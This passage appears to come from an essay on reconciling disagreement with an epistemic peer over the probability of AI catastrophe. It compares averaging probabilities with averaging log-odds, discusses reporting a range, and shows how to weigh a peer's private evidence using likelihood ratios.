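Averaging probabilities, however, gives a very different result from averaging log-odds. The lowest final forecast in the collaboration was 0.0001%. Averaging that probability with 25% gives 12.5%, about the same as if the skeptic had said zero. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.06%, so an extreme skeptic has a huge influence. The ordinary average is better if you are unsure whose reading is right, because a small chance that the higher estimate is correct should keep your credence well above the skeptic's.

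You could also report a range, such as 1.3% to 14%. This is often the most honest answer if you are advising someone else, since a single figure would hide the disagreement. Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. One skeptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die justified the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A range is less useful if the decision depends on which part of the range is correct. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, you still have to decide whether to take it.

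Finally, you could keep your view and adjust only for your peer's private evidence. This is most justified when you have found a specific mistake in your peer's reading of the literature. Your peer's baseline then gives you little reason to doubt yours, just as you wouldn't average your answer with one that you know contains an arithmetic error. But understanding the other side and still disagreeing is not enough. Both groups in the collaboration did that, and their medians were still 20 percentage points apart, so at least one group must have been badly wrong about what the evidence supports.

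Comparing arguments first makes sense, since you may disagree about less than you thought. If you still can't identify a mistake on either side, it is hard to justify giving your peer's estimate no weight, so some kind of average of the two estimates is better than keeping your own.

### Questions to ask first

Before you change your credence, it helps to ask your peer what they have seen that you haven't. A report or an argument that you have already taken into account is not a new reason to update. A peer who has seen confidential test results may be unable to describe them, but can still tell you how much the results changed their credence.

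The next step is to ask your peer what they would believe without their private evidence. If they would be at 20% instead of 25%, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and should move you from 1% to only 1.3%. If they would be at 5%, it has a likelihood ratio of 6.3 and should move you to 6%. Their answer will be rough, because it is hard to imagine not knowing something you have known for years, but you need it to tell these two cases apart.

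You should also ask your peer whom they are relying on. They may have gone from 5% to 25% after talking to a colleague at an AI company. You should then count the colleague's evidence once, even if other people repeat it. If the colleague was only passing on an essay that you have read, you shouldn't count it at all.

Your peer needs the same answers from you. If you have no private evidence and your 1% is just your reading of the public literature, they might assume that you know something reassuring unless you tell them otherwise.
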